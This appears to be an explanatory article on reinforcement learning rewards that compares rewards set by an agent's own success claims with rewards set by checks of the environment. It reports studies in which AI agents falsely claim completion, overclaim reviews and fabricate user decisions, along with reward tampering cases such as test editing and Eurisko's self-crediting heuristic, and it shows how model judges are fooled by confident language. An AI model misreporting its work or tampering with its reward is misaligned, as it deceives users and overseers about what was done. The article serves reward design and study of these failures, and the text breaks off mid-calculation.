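# Self-Reported Success and Verified Outcomes as Rewards in Reinforcement Learning

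## What a reward signal is and how to trace what it depends on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward, or reward signal. The agent acts, a person or another program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers used this method to build the systems that defeated top professionals at Go, and now use it to teach large language models mathematics, programming and tasks done through software tools, such as changing a booking.

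The reward for an agent that does such work can depend on what the agent says about its work, such as a closing message that announces success, or on a check of what changed, such as whether the booking system now holds the new flight. The choice matters because the reward is the only signal during training that distinguishes good behaviour from bad.

In the standard loop described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward. The state is the situation the agent faces. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative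 reward for breaking it. The agent aims to maximise its total reward over the long run, so a step that earns nothing now can still be worth taking.

The same terms apply to a language model. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or a fragment of one) as the action, and the model as the policy. When the agent uses tools, the results of its calls and the customer's replies are added to the text that the next step depends on. Designers often give a single reward *R* at the end of an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task.

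Policy gradient methods, a large family of training algorithms, adjust the weights θ of the policy π in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where *J* is the expected reward, *a* and *s* are the actions and states of an episode, and *b* is a baseline, such as the average of recent rewards. In words: training makes every action in a better-than-usual episode more likely, and every action in a worse-than-usual episode less likely. The task appears nowhere in the formula. It enters only through *R*.

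### A refund agent with two reward designs

Suppose a customer asks an airline's customer service agent for a refund. The agent can look up the booking, call a refund tool and write a closing message. Suppose also that 30% of its honest attempts succeed. In the other 70%, it picks the wrong booking or leaves out a required step, and no refund goes through.

Under the *message design*, the agent earns 1 if it writes "refund processed" and 0 otherwise. Under the *database design*, a script queries the airline's records after the conversation, and the agent earns 1 if the refund is there and 0 otherwise. The closing message is a self-report, which is any output in which an agent assesses its own success. The script is a state check, a procedure that reads the environment after the agent has acted to determine whether the task was done. A grounded reward is a reward set by a state check.

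A false success is an agent's claim of completion that contradicts the state of the environment. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that told a customer a $686 refund had gone to the card, although the database held no record of it.

The two designs can give identical rewards at the start of training. An agent that writes "refund processed" only when the refund went through earns 0.3 on average under both, so *b* is 0.3 under both. If the agent then fails once and writes "refund processed" anyway, *R* − *b* is +0.7 under the message design, and training makes the false sentence more likely. If it had admitted the failure, *R* − *b* would have been −0.3, and training would have made the admission less likely.

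The database design gives 0 after a failed attempt, whatever the agent writes. Every possible message *m* then carries the same weight of −0.3, and the pushes cancel on average:

$$\sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid s)=\nabla_\theta \sum_m \pi_\theta(m \mid s)=0$$

The probabilities of the messages must add up to 1, so a reward that favors all of them equally leaves their probabilities unchanged. The grounded reward gives the agent no reason to report falsely, but it doesn't teach the agent to report honestly either.

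With enough training under the message design, the average reward climbs to 1. If the agent still makes honest attempts at the task, 70% of its closing messages are now false. But training no longer supports those attempts or the skill behind the original 30% success rate, because once claiming success is enough to earn full reward, the same cancellation applies to the tool calls. On average, a reward puts pressure only on the things it depends on, so a designer needs to know what those are.

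### Intended and observed reward

In training, an agent optimises only the reward it receives, which is seldom what the designer wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates the *intended reward*, which encourages completion of the intended task, from the *observed reward*, the number the agent receives. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) writes the intended reward as *R\**(*s*), a function of the true state of the world, and the observed reward as *R̃*(*o*), a function of some observation of that state.

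The best-known example of observed reward differing from intended reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers trained an agent with the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The agent earned a high observed reward and almost no intended reward by circling in a lagoon and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues recount that it scored on average 20% higher than human players, though it kept catching fire and never needed to finish the course.

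Designers still use such stand-ins for two reasons, which Dharna and colleagues illustrate. First, agents may reach the true goal too rarely to learn from it. In the dungeon game NetHack, winning is easy to detect, but agents win so seldom that a reward for winning alone gives them no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train them on the game score, though in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Second, a goal such as an appropriately polite tone may be too hard to write down.

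Refunds partly share the second difficulty. A good refund goes to the right customer, in the right amount, under fare rules that allow it. A script that checks for any refund on the booking tests only part of this, so the database design is still a proxy for the intended reward, though a much closer one than the message.

An observed reward can also be wrong because the process that produces it has failed. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the examples of a bug in the evaluation program, a deceived supervisor and a hijacked reward channel. They also imagine a household robot that learns to stand in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They model all these failures with a single function that maps the true reward in each state to the observed reward. Ordinary noise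 averages out over many episodes, but these errors do not, because the agent learns to return to the states where the error most inflates its reward.

### Two routes from an action to the reward

An action can raise the observed reward by changing the state of the task or by another route, such as changing the rule that determines the reward. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a small grid world where both are possible. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the user wants diamonds. Word blocks on the grid spell out which objects count, and the agent can push those too. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent gets the most reward by first pushing the reward word to make rocks count, then collecting rocks. A standard reinforcement learning agent quickly learned to do this.

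In that grid, the action can affect the reward through the position of the diamonds or through the rule. In the refund example, the designer wants the agent's actions to affect the reward through the refund tool and the airline's records. The message design also allows a shorter route, in which the agent's sentence affects the reward directly.

Africa and Ting's notation for the difference uses *a* for the action, *s′* for the state that follows it, and *o* for the observation from which the reward is computed.

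- **O(o | s′)**: the observation depends only on the new state. The agent can affect the reward only by affecting *s′*.
- **O(o | s′, a)**: the observation also depends directly on the action. Two actions that leave the world in the same state can earn different rewards.

In the database design, *o* is the result of a query, so two conversations that end with the same records earn the same reward. In the message design, *o* is the agent's own sentence, and the reward is computed without *s′*. In the purest case, the agent's action is a pair, an answer *y* and a grade *g* for that answer, and *R̃* = *g*. Africa and Ting prove that a top grade then earns more reward than every honest assessment of imperfect work.

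The notation depends on what the designer includes in the state. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues note that a reward that depends on actions can always be rewritten as one that depends only on states, by enlarging the state. An engineer who stores the conversation transcript in *s′* could therefore write the message design as O(*o* | *s′*) without making it any safer. The distinction is useful only if *s′* contains the facts the task is about, here bookings and payments, and excludes the agent's account of them.

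In the grid world, the rule for the reward is part of the environment, as is a test file on a computer that the agent controls. An agent that edits such a file changes the state, so O(*o* | *s′*) alone is also not enough to identify the problem. The 2021 paper handles this by giving the reward function its own parameter. The observed reward at time *t* is *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) and the intended one is *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ\*), so one can ask whether any action can change Θₜ.

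### How to trace a reward

These distinctions lead to a procedure that needs no mathematics.

1. Start from the number that the training program uses.
2. List everything that writes to it, then everything that writes to those things, and so on back to the agent's actions or to something outside the agent's reach.
3. Ask of each item whether the agent can change it without doing the task.

A list of what a reward depends on should cover more than the scoring formula. Everitt and colleagues identify three parts of a typical reward process: the implemented reward function, the mechanism that collects data for it and, in some systems, a way for users to update it. The list should also include reference answers and the connection that carries the result back to training.

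In the message design, the reward comes from matching text that the agent writes, and the agent can write that text without issuing a refund. The database design has more dependencies to trace. Its reward comes from a comparison script, so the trace has to cover who can edit the script and which machine it runs on. The script reads an expected record from a task file, so the trace also has to cover whether the agent can open that file. Finally, the script reads the refunds table. If the agent can write to that table only through the refund tool, and the tool itself moves the money, the table is reliable evidence of a refund. If the agent has general database credentials, it can insert a row without paying anyone.

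Everitt and colleagues trace what a reward depends on by drawing its causes as a diagram of arrows. They show that an agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. A missing path therefore rules out an incentive, but an existing path shows only that one is possible, since the agent may lack the skill to exert that influence, or the effect on the reward may be zero.

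The table applies the procedure to seven common designs, ordered from most to least dependent on the agent's word.

| Reward design | What sets the number | How the agent could raise it without issuing the refund |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own grade | A score in the agent's output | Write the top score |
| A "done" flag | A status field that the agent fills in | Set the field to "success" |
| Agreement among the agent's own answers | How often several attempts give the same answer | Give the same wrong answer every time |
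| A judge reading the closing message | A second model's opinion of the text | Write a more confident message |
| A judge reading the tool logs | A second model's opinion of calls and results | Make calls that resemble a finished job |
| Tests run in the agent's workspace | Test code and files on a machine the agent can edit | Edit the tests or the files they read |
| A database comparison on a separate machine | Final records set against the expected ones | Produce records that match but do not serve the customer |

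A status flag set by the agent is a self-report, just like a sentence claiming success, though it looks more objective because it is a structured field in a database. In AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, agents write a success or fail status when they finish. Advani had to exclude two of four agent architectures from the analysis because they wrote "success" every time they completed a run, whatever the outcome.

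Agreement among an agent's answers is a *self-derived reward* because it comes from the agent's outputs, though the agent isn't asked to grade them. It works to the extent that the agent's most frequent answer is correct. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared self-derived rewards, including majority voting, with external rewards on reasoning tasks and found that the self-derived rewards were consistently weaker.

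When a judge assigns the reward, the agent may still write most of what the judge reads. Advani found that judge models treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. Tool logs are better evidence because the results in them come from the environment. But the agent still chooses which calls to make, and the judge has to infer the resulting state from those calls. In AppWorld, where judges saw only sequences of calls, they tended to treat longer and more complex sequences as successful.

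The row on workspace tests shows the limits of the ordering. These tests don't depend on what the agent claims, but they may be easier to corrupt than a judge on another machine. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) notes that machine-learning engineering tasks often put the scoring code inside the agent's workspace, where the agent can raise its score either by improving the model or by compromising the measurement. The benchmark therefore compares the score visible to the agent with a reference score from untouched code. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) uses a stricter setup, in which the evaluator queries the state of the world and the network blocks the agent from reaching the evaluator. The experimenters confirm this block on every run. "Separate machine" in the last row means this kind of separation.

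The last row does not always give the best training signal either. *Agent World Model* (2026) trained agents with three kinds of reward. A model judge that read the record of the run gave the weakest results. Code that inspected database differences and the final answer did better, but it sometimes marked good work as failed when the environment was faulty. The best results came from a model judge that received the database differences as evidence. That reward again depends on a model's opinion, but the opinion is about evidence that the agent did not write.

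Some tasks require the agent to tell the user something. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes how an attempt in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, succeeds when both the final database state and the required communications match the specification. If the agent must tell the customer the refund amount, that message is part of the task, and checking it for the right amount is legitimate. It becomes a problem when the same message is also used as evidence that the money was sent.

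Common labels for rewards do not show what a reward depends on. Pan and colleagues, for example, sort designs into model-based, rule-based and self-reward, according to how the number is computed. A rule-based reward is often reliable for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but a rule that matches the text "refund processed" can give a reward when no refund was made.

### Reward hacking and its kinds

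*Reward hacking* is the general name for getting observed reward without the intended result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave it its first formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. With *J* for the expected total under each reward, and any two policies π and π′ under consideration:

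$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi)\;\Rightarrow\; J_{R}(\pi') \ge J_{R}(\pi)$$

A single counterexample breaks the condition, and the message design has one. The honest agent scores 0.3 on both the proxy and the true reward, while an agent that only writes the sentence scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. The database design can also fail. If the script accepts a refund of any size, an agent that always issues one cent scores 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. Grounding removes one way of cheating but leaves others open, so a grounded reward is not necessarily unhackable.

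The one-cent refund is *specification gaming*, in which the agent satisfies an intact check without doing the intended task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over. The height was measured correctly, but it was the wrong thing to measure because the face could be raised without stacking the blocks.

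*Reward tampering* is reward hacking that alters the check, its inputs or the channel that carries its result. For example, an agent tampers with its reward if it rewrites the comparison script or inserts a fake row in the refunds table.

*Wireheading* is an older word for much the same thing, used mainly when the agent takes direct control of its reward. The term goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a lever for stimulation instead of eating.

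Authors define reward hacking, tampering and wireheading differently. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter divide reward hacking into gaming and tampering, and the 2021 paper likewise excludes gaming from its definition of tampering. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one of the challenges within specification gaming. Africa and Ting define wireheading as the part of reward hacking that interferes with the measurement, and they include grade inflation in it. *Defining AI wireheading* uses the word only for an agent that manipulates some narrow measurement instead of moving towards the goal. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading as three of six separate categories.

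One example can fit several of these categories. In an experiment with human judges, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming, and Africa and Ting cite it as ordinary reward hacking, distinct from wireheading. But the 2021 paper has a category for inappropriate influence on the information that a reward function receives, and a hand that blocks the camera's view fits it well.

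A second disagreement concerns training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post, points out that the term covers both a training process that reinforces behaviour its developers did not want and a model that cheats on a task somebody has just given it. A coding agent that overwrites the tests in a customer's project is cheating on its task, but its behaviour alone does not show whether a faulty training reward taught it to do so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" mainly for training and "specification gaming" for deployment. The training sense is the one that matters when designing a reward.

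Distinguishing gaming from tampering is useful even where the terms overlap, because the two need different fixes. Africa and Ting observe that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification, while wireheading calls for an architecture in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. For example, a stricter script that also compares amounts would prevent the one-cent refund, but it would not stop an agent that can edit the script.

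## Comparing what agents report with what they did

A designer can measure how accurate an agent's reports are before basing any reward on them. The designer runs the agent on a sample of tasks, without training it, and compares its claims with the results of a state check on the same attempts.

### Filling a two-by-two table

1. Let the agent work until it declares the task done or gives up, and record what it claimed.
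2. Run a state check that uses nothing the agent wrote about its own success.
3. Count the attempts in each combination of claim and outcome.

An agent's claims are easiest to record if it has to enter them in a field. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot a tool for ending a task, with fields for a status of success or failure and a summary. A separate test of the simulated rooms showed that the language model controlling the robot was sometimes wrong about whether it had succeeded. The reports also went into a searchable memory for later tasks, so a false report of success could mislead future attempts.

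The agent should decide when to stop. If the environment ended every successful attempt automatically, the experimenters would never see what the agent claims when it succeeds. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 30 robot manipulation tasks, lets an attempt continue after the robot reaches the goal and withholds the scorer's verdict from the agent.

Suppose a refund agent makes 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed, and sometimes writes "refund processed" when no refund exists.

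| | Refund in the records | No refund in the records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 29 | 33 | 62 |
| Agent does not claim success | 1 | 37 | 38 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The table gives two error rates:

$$P(\text{claim}\mid\text{failure})=\tfrac{33}{70}\approx 47\%\qquad P(\text{failure}\mid\text{claim})=\tfrac{33}{62}\approx 53\%$$

The first rate matters most to someone who plans to reward claims of success, because it measures how often a failed attempt would already earn full reward. The second matters to a customer who has just read the agent's message.

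The second rate also depends on the agent's skill. If 90 of 100 attempts succeeded and the agent misreported its failures at the same rate as before, only about 5% of its claims would be false. More accurate claims are therefore not evidence of more honest reporting. With 70 failures, a measured misreporting rate of 47% is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 59%.

### False success in customer service, apps and robotics

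Advani measured the first rate on 9,876 attempts at tau2-bench tasks by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's check of the final state marked 1,730 attempts as failures. Advani sorted their closing messages with two sets of text patterns, one for claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and one for admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. Advani counted a message as a false success if it matched only the first set, an honest failure if it matched only the second, and ambiguous if it matched both or neither.

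False successes made up 45% of failures in airline tasks, 48% in retail and 3% in telecom. The three domains together had 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A person who read 200 of the failed attempts agreed with the pattern-based label for 91.5% of them.

Even with this agreement, the label can count a truthful message as a false success when the task failed at a different step from the one the message describes. For example, an agent might cancel the right booking, refund the wrong amount, and truthfully report, "Your booking has been cancelled." The label means that a claim of completion accompanied a failed task, which is what matters for a reward, but not that every sentence in the message was false.

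Advani did not classify the messages of successful attempts, so the two-by-two table has data only for failed attempts. Still, at least 7% of all success claims were false, because the 616 false claims would make up that share even if all 8,146 successful attempts had ended in a claim of success.

In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently, agents admitted 79% of their failures. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when another party can see the result. But Advani presents this explanation only as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has just one such domain, with 15 false successes, and that domain also differs from the rest in other ways. Rates also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

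For AppWorld, Advani used the agents' status field, which avoids the difficulty of interpreting prose. In the filtered data, 75.8% of failures carried the status "success". The filter matters a great deal here. It leaves out:

- **The two agent architectures that wrote "success" after every finished run**
- **3,120 attempts with no status**, in which the agent stopped partway
- **All successful attempts**, so that the remaining 1,879 are failures with an explicit status

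Leaving out those two architectures lowers the rate, but leaving out the attempts with no status raises it. Of the attempts with no status, 1,042 came from the two architectures that Advani kept. If all 1,042 were counted as failures without a claim, the rate would drop from 75.8% to about 49%. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were also old, so the rate is weak evidence about current ones.

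Newer agents did no better in the robot study of November 2026. Bai and colleagues tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, two coding agents that controlled simulated robot arms through software tools. Of the failed attempts, 82.1% ended in a completion claim for Claude Code and 70.9% for Codex. The study also gives the share of attempts with a claim and the share of claims that were false, which is enough to reconstruct the whole table, here per 100 attempts:

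| Agent | Claimed and succeeded | Claimed and failed | No claim, succeeded | No claim, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 70 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| Codex | 72 | 20 | 0 | 8 |

An attempt was only slightly more likely to have succeeded when the agent claimed success. Claude Code succeeded in 70% of all attempts and in 74% of those where it claimed success. The absence of a claim was much more informative, because almost all attempts without one had failed.

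### Judges that read the agent's account

Many developers use a model judge because it saves them from writing a state check. Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on 295 tau2-bench attempts, and computed a suspicion score *S* from each judge's verdict and confidence.

The measure of success was the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

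$$\text{AUROC}=P(S_{\text{false}}>S_{\text{true}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{false}}=S_{\text{true}})$$

Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The highest score from any judge was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message. With the message left in and the same basic question, the same judge scored 0.576. Adding the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised that to 0.632.

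The best support for Advani's explanation, that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success, comes from comparing false successes with honest failures. Both are failed attempts, so a good judge would give them similar suspicion scores. Instead, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, which means that in 70 to 82% of pairs the judge gave the higher suspicion score to the agent that admitted its failure.

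The agent's language explains only part of the judges' errors. When Advani removed all the agent's prose and left only the customer's requests and the tool records, the best judge still scored only 0.605. The judges evidently also had trouble working out the final state from a list of calls. In another test, a model rewrote honest admissions as confident claims and left the tool calls unchanged, which changed the judges' verdicts in 24% of cases.

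Judges did better in *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), where the failed tasks involved missing files or unavailable sources. Two judge models scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on the same measure. This may be partly because the comparison group included honest admissions of failure, which a judge can recognise from the report alone. Advani's comparison between true and false claims of success is harder, and it is closer to the distinction a reward needs to reflect.

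If a developer used one of Advani's judges to set the reward, an agent would usually get a higher reward for falsely claiming success than for admitting failure. The reward would still depend on the self-report, because the judge's score reflects the agent's claim.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of attempts, the classifier caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But the classifier learned from examples that a state check had already sorted into successes and failures, and half of its flags were false alarms. Advani recommends it for choosing which attempts people should review. If it were used as a reward, the agent could learn to get around it by choosing other words.

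### False reports about the work itself

A database query can confirm a refund, but a claim such as "I reviewed every file" has to be checked against the log of what the agent did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used such logs to test twelve models on five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files for a task fitted into each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

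The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They reported these incomplete runs as follows:

- **Explicit overclaim, 52.8%**: the agent falsely claimed a complete review.
- **Omission, 27.5%**: the agent made no such claim but did not mention the gap.
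- **Admission, 19.6%**: the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.

Counting only explicit false claims can produce a misleading ranking of models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but it did not mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made that false claim in 59% of its incomplete runs and admitted the gap in the rest.

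The false reports also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review had gaps.

The researchers also required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This increased the share of complete reviews, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Agents can do better work without reporting it more accurately, and a reward for finding defects would encourage only the better work.

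A model judge assigned the three labels. Its task was easier than that of Advani's judges because it received the agent's report and a computed list of the files the agent had and had not read, and only had to compare the two. The study's main limit is its choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and refined them mainly against Claude Opus. The 67.9% figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary reviews.

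### Reports in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, provides the best evidence from everyday use. It covers about 8,600 sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset and the lab's own work. Transluce looked for *overselling*, in which an agent's statements would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly tested than the record supports. It found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of its own. Severe cases, with serious consequences or blatant misconduct, made up 1.8% and 0.1% respectively.

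The 34.7% is a share of all sessions, so it isn't comparable with Advani's shares of failures. The standard was also stricter, because a session counted if the agent made one misleading claim, even about a side issue or one it later corrected. The two sets of sessions came from different users with different tasks, and the data don't show which of these differences explains the sixfold gap.

Transluce had no state check for these sessions and relied on a model judge, Claude Opus 5. It instructed the judge to match every claim with a tool result or note that none existed. A second model challenged each severe verdict but did not review the milder cases, which were much more numerous. Transluce also found misleading omissions hard to detect, so its count may be too low.

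*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used developers' objections to identify misbehaviour in 20,574 sessions. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misbehaviour it found. This method misses any false report that a developer believed.

### Lies or mistakes

A false claim is a lie only if the agent had grounds to know it was false and made it anyway. Xu and colleagues argue that a record of actions cannot establish intent, and they define the failure without it. Let φ_exec be 1 if the record supports completion and 0 otherwise, and let φ_report be 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion. A report is unfaithful when

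$$\phi_{\text{exec}}<\phi_{\text{report}}$$

Several results show that agents often had the information they needed to recognise failure. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the final camera images that the robot agent had already received. The judge recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model as the agent, but without the history of the attempt. The agents made most of their false claims (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex) without looking at the scene again. This suggests that poor checking was a bigger problem than poor visual recognition, but it doesn't show that the agents recognised the failures and concealed them.

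Xu and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on three small open models. It distinguished false completion reports from faithful ones with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, so the activations contain information about whether a report will be accurate. But every false report in the data came from a task with an obstacle, such as a missing file, so the probe may have partly detected the obstacle. Finding evidence of a failed tool call in the activations also doesn't show that the model represents its report as false.

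When the researchers asked agents to disclose their limitations, the share of false completion reports fell from 73.6% to 33.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 57.9% to 37.7% for Gemma3-12B. Evidently, many of the agents could have reported more accurately from the start, although the instruction may also have made them check more carefully.

Individual cases range from agents persuading themselves that they succeeded to agents inventing information. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned that an action should have worked and then reported that it had. Transluce describes a coding agent whose tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a specific decision for each one and saved them all as the user's choices. The judging instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* classify a claim as a mistake if the agent had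 some basis for it, such as a misread log, and as fabrication if it had none. By that standard, the sixteen decisions were fabricated, regardless of whether the agent "believed" them.

The evidence supports a mixture of causes and doesn't show what share of false claims were lies. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming, neither of which requires an intention to deceive. Evaluators may have rated convincing reports above candid ones during training. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never distinguished doing the work from claiming it. The researchers did not test either explanation.

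Whether an agent's false claim is a lie or a mistake makes little difference to the choice of reward. Training makes a rewarded claim more likely in either case, because the policy gradient formula has no term for the agent's beliefs.

Rewarding claims of success also discourages agents from checking their work. Suppose the refund agent can query the booking before it writes its closing message. Under the message design, it always earns 1 if it claims success without checking, but only 0.3 on average if it checks and reports truthfully, because the refund exists 30% of the time. Training would therefore make the agent query less often, and it would make more false claims even if it never knowingly lied. Under the database design, querying can increase the agent's reward, because an agent that finds the refund missing can try again.

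## What happens when an agent's own grade is its reward

The agents in the previous section received no reward for their false claims. If the reward depends on such claims, a learning system can raise its score by changing what it records about itself. One of the earliest known examples is about four decades old.

### Eurisko

In 1976, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived Eurisko, a program that searched for new concepts in fields such as mathematics and chip design, and in a war game about spaceship fleets. It also searched for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Each heuristic had a Worth, a number up to 1000 that reflected how useful it had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko preferred heuristics with a higher Worth.

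*A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (Lenat, 1983) describes how H59, one of the first heuristics the program produced, quickly reached a Worth of 999. At first Lenat could not see why it was so valuable. Closer monitoring showed that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 "put its own name down as one of the discoverers".

Worth was Eurisko's observed reward, and one of its inputs was a list of discoverers that every heuristic could edit. H59 gained credit by adding itself to that list, like an agent that fills in its own "done" flag. Lenat had difficulty preventing this because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify.

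Later accounts differ in the details. Johnson (1984) describes a heuristic that looked for the concepts with the highest Worth and inserted its own name in their "My Creator" slots. His article, *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, is a magazine-style profile based partly on interviews with Lenat. In the account on the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, the heuristic claimed credit for other useful heuristics, whereas Lenat wrote that it claimed credit for conjectures.

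Lenat's paper is a first-hand account written close to the time of the run, but it includes no log, and the other versions of the story appear to go back to him. According to White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, the program had few eyewitnesses and Lenat kept its code private. The code turned up in a Stanford archive in November 2023, after his death, and a user has since run it almost unchanged, so it may be possible to test the story independently.

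### The self-grading problem

In the modern counterpart, the agent grades its own answer and receives that grade as its reward. Africa and Ting let the grade range from 0 to 1, so for a single step the agent's best choice is to give itself a 1.

Their lemma extends this to a sequence of steps in which a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the value of later rewards. It concerns an action *a*_w that manipulates the reward, here giving the top grade regardless of quality, and makes three assumptions:

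1. **Manipulation**: *a*_w always earns an expected observed reward of 1, the maximum.
2. **Task limit**: actions that affect the reward only by changing the state earn at most *r*_task on average, and *r*_task is less than 1.
3. **Availability**: the agent can take *a*_w in every state.

Let *Q\**(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The lemma is that *Q\**(*s*, *a*_w) is greater than *Q\**(*s*, *a*) for every task action *a*.

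The proof compares two totals. An agent that always takes *a*_w earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no agent can earn more, because 1 is the highest reward at each step. An agent that takes a task action first and then acts optimally earns at most *r*_task now and γ/(1 − γ) later. The difference is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0$$

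The discount factor cancels out, so giving more weight to future rewards does not make honest grading any more attractive. The refund agent's honest reports earn an average reward of 0.3, which is 0.7 less per step than it would get by always reporting success.

If honest work already earns the maximum reward, the task no longer limits what an honest agent can earn, and the gain from inflating grades can shrink to zero. An agent that solves every problem has no reason to inflate its grades, but it also has no reason to keep solving the problems, because it would earn the same reward by giving a wrong answer the top grade.

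An agent can still have an incentive to make false claims under a weaker manipulation assumption. If a false claim earned a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, it would still earn 0.2 more than honest reports, which earn 0.3. The incentive disappears only when a false claim earns no more than honest work.

Availability fails if, for example, the operator shuts the agent down after its first false claim. The agent then receives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, honest work at 0.3 per step has a discounted return of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, so honesty has the higher return. But to detect the false claim, the operator needs evidence other than the agent's own report.

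### Three training steps for the refund agent

The lemma describes optimal behaviour, which training might not reach. A small calculation shows how training moves towards it under the message design, where the agent gets a reward of 1 for writing "refund processed".

As before, 30% of attempts succeed, and the agent always reports those correctly. After a failure it falsely claims success with probability *p*, controlled by a single weight θ through *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward and its gradient are

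$$J=0.3+0.7p\qquad \frac{dJ}{d\theta}=0.7\,p(1-p)$$

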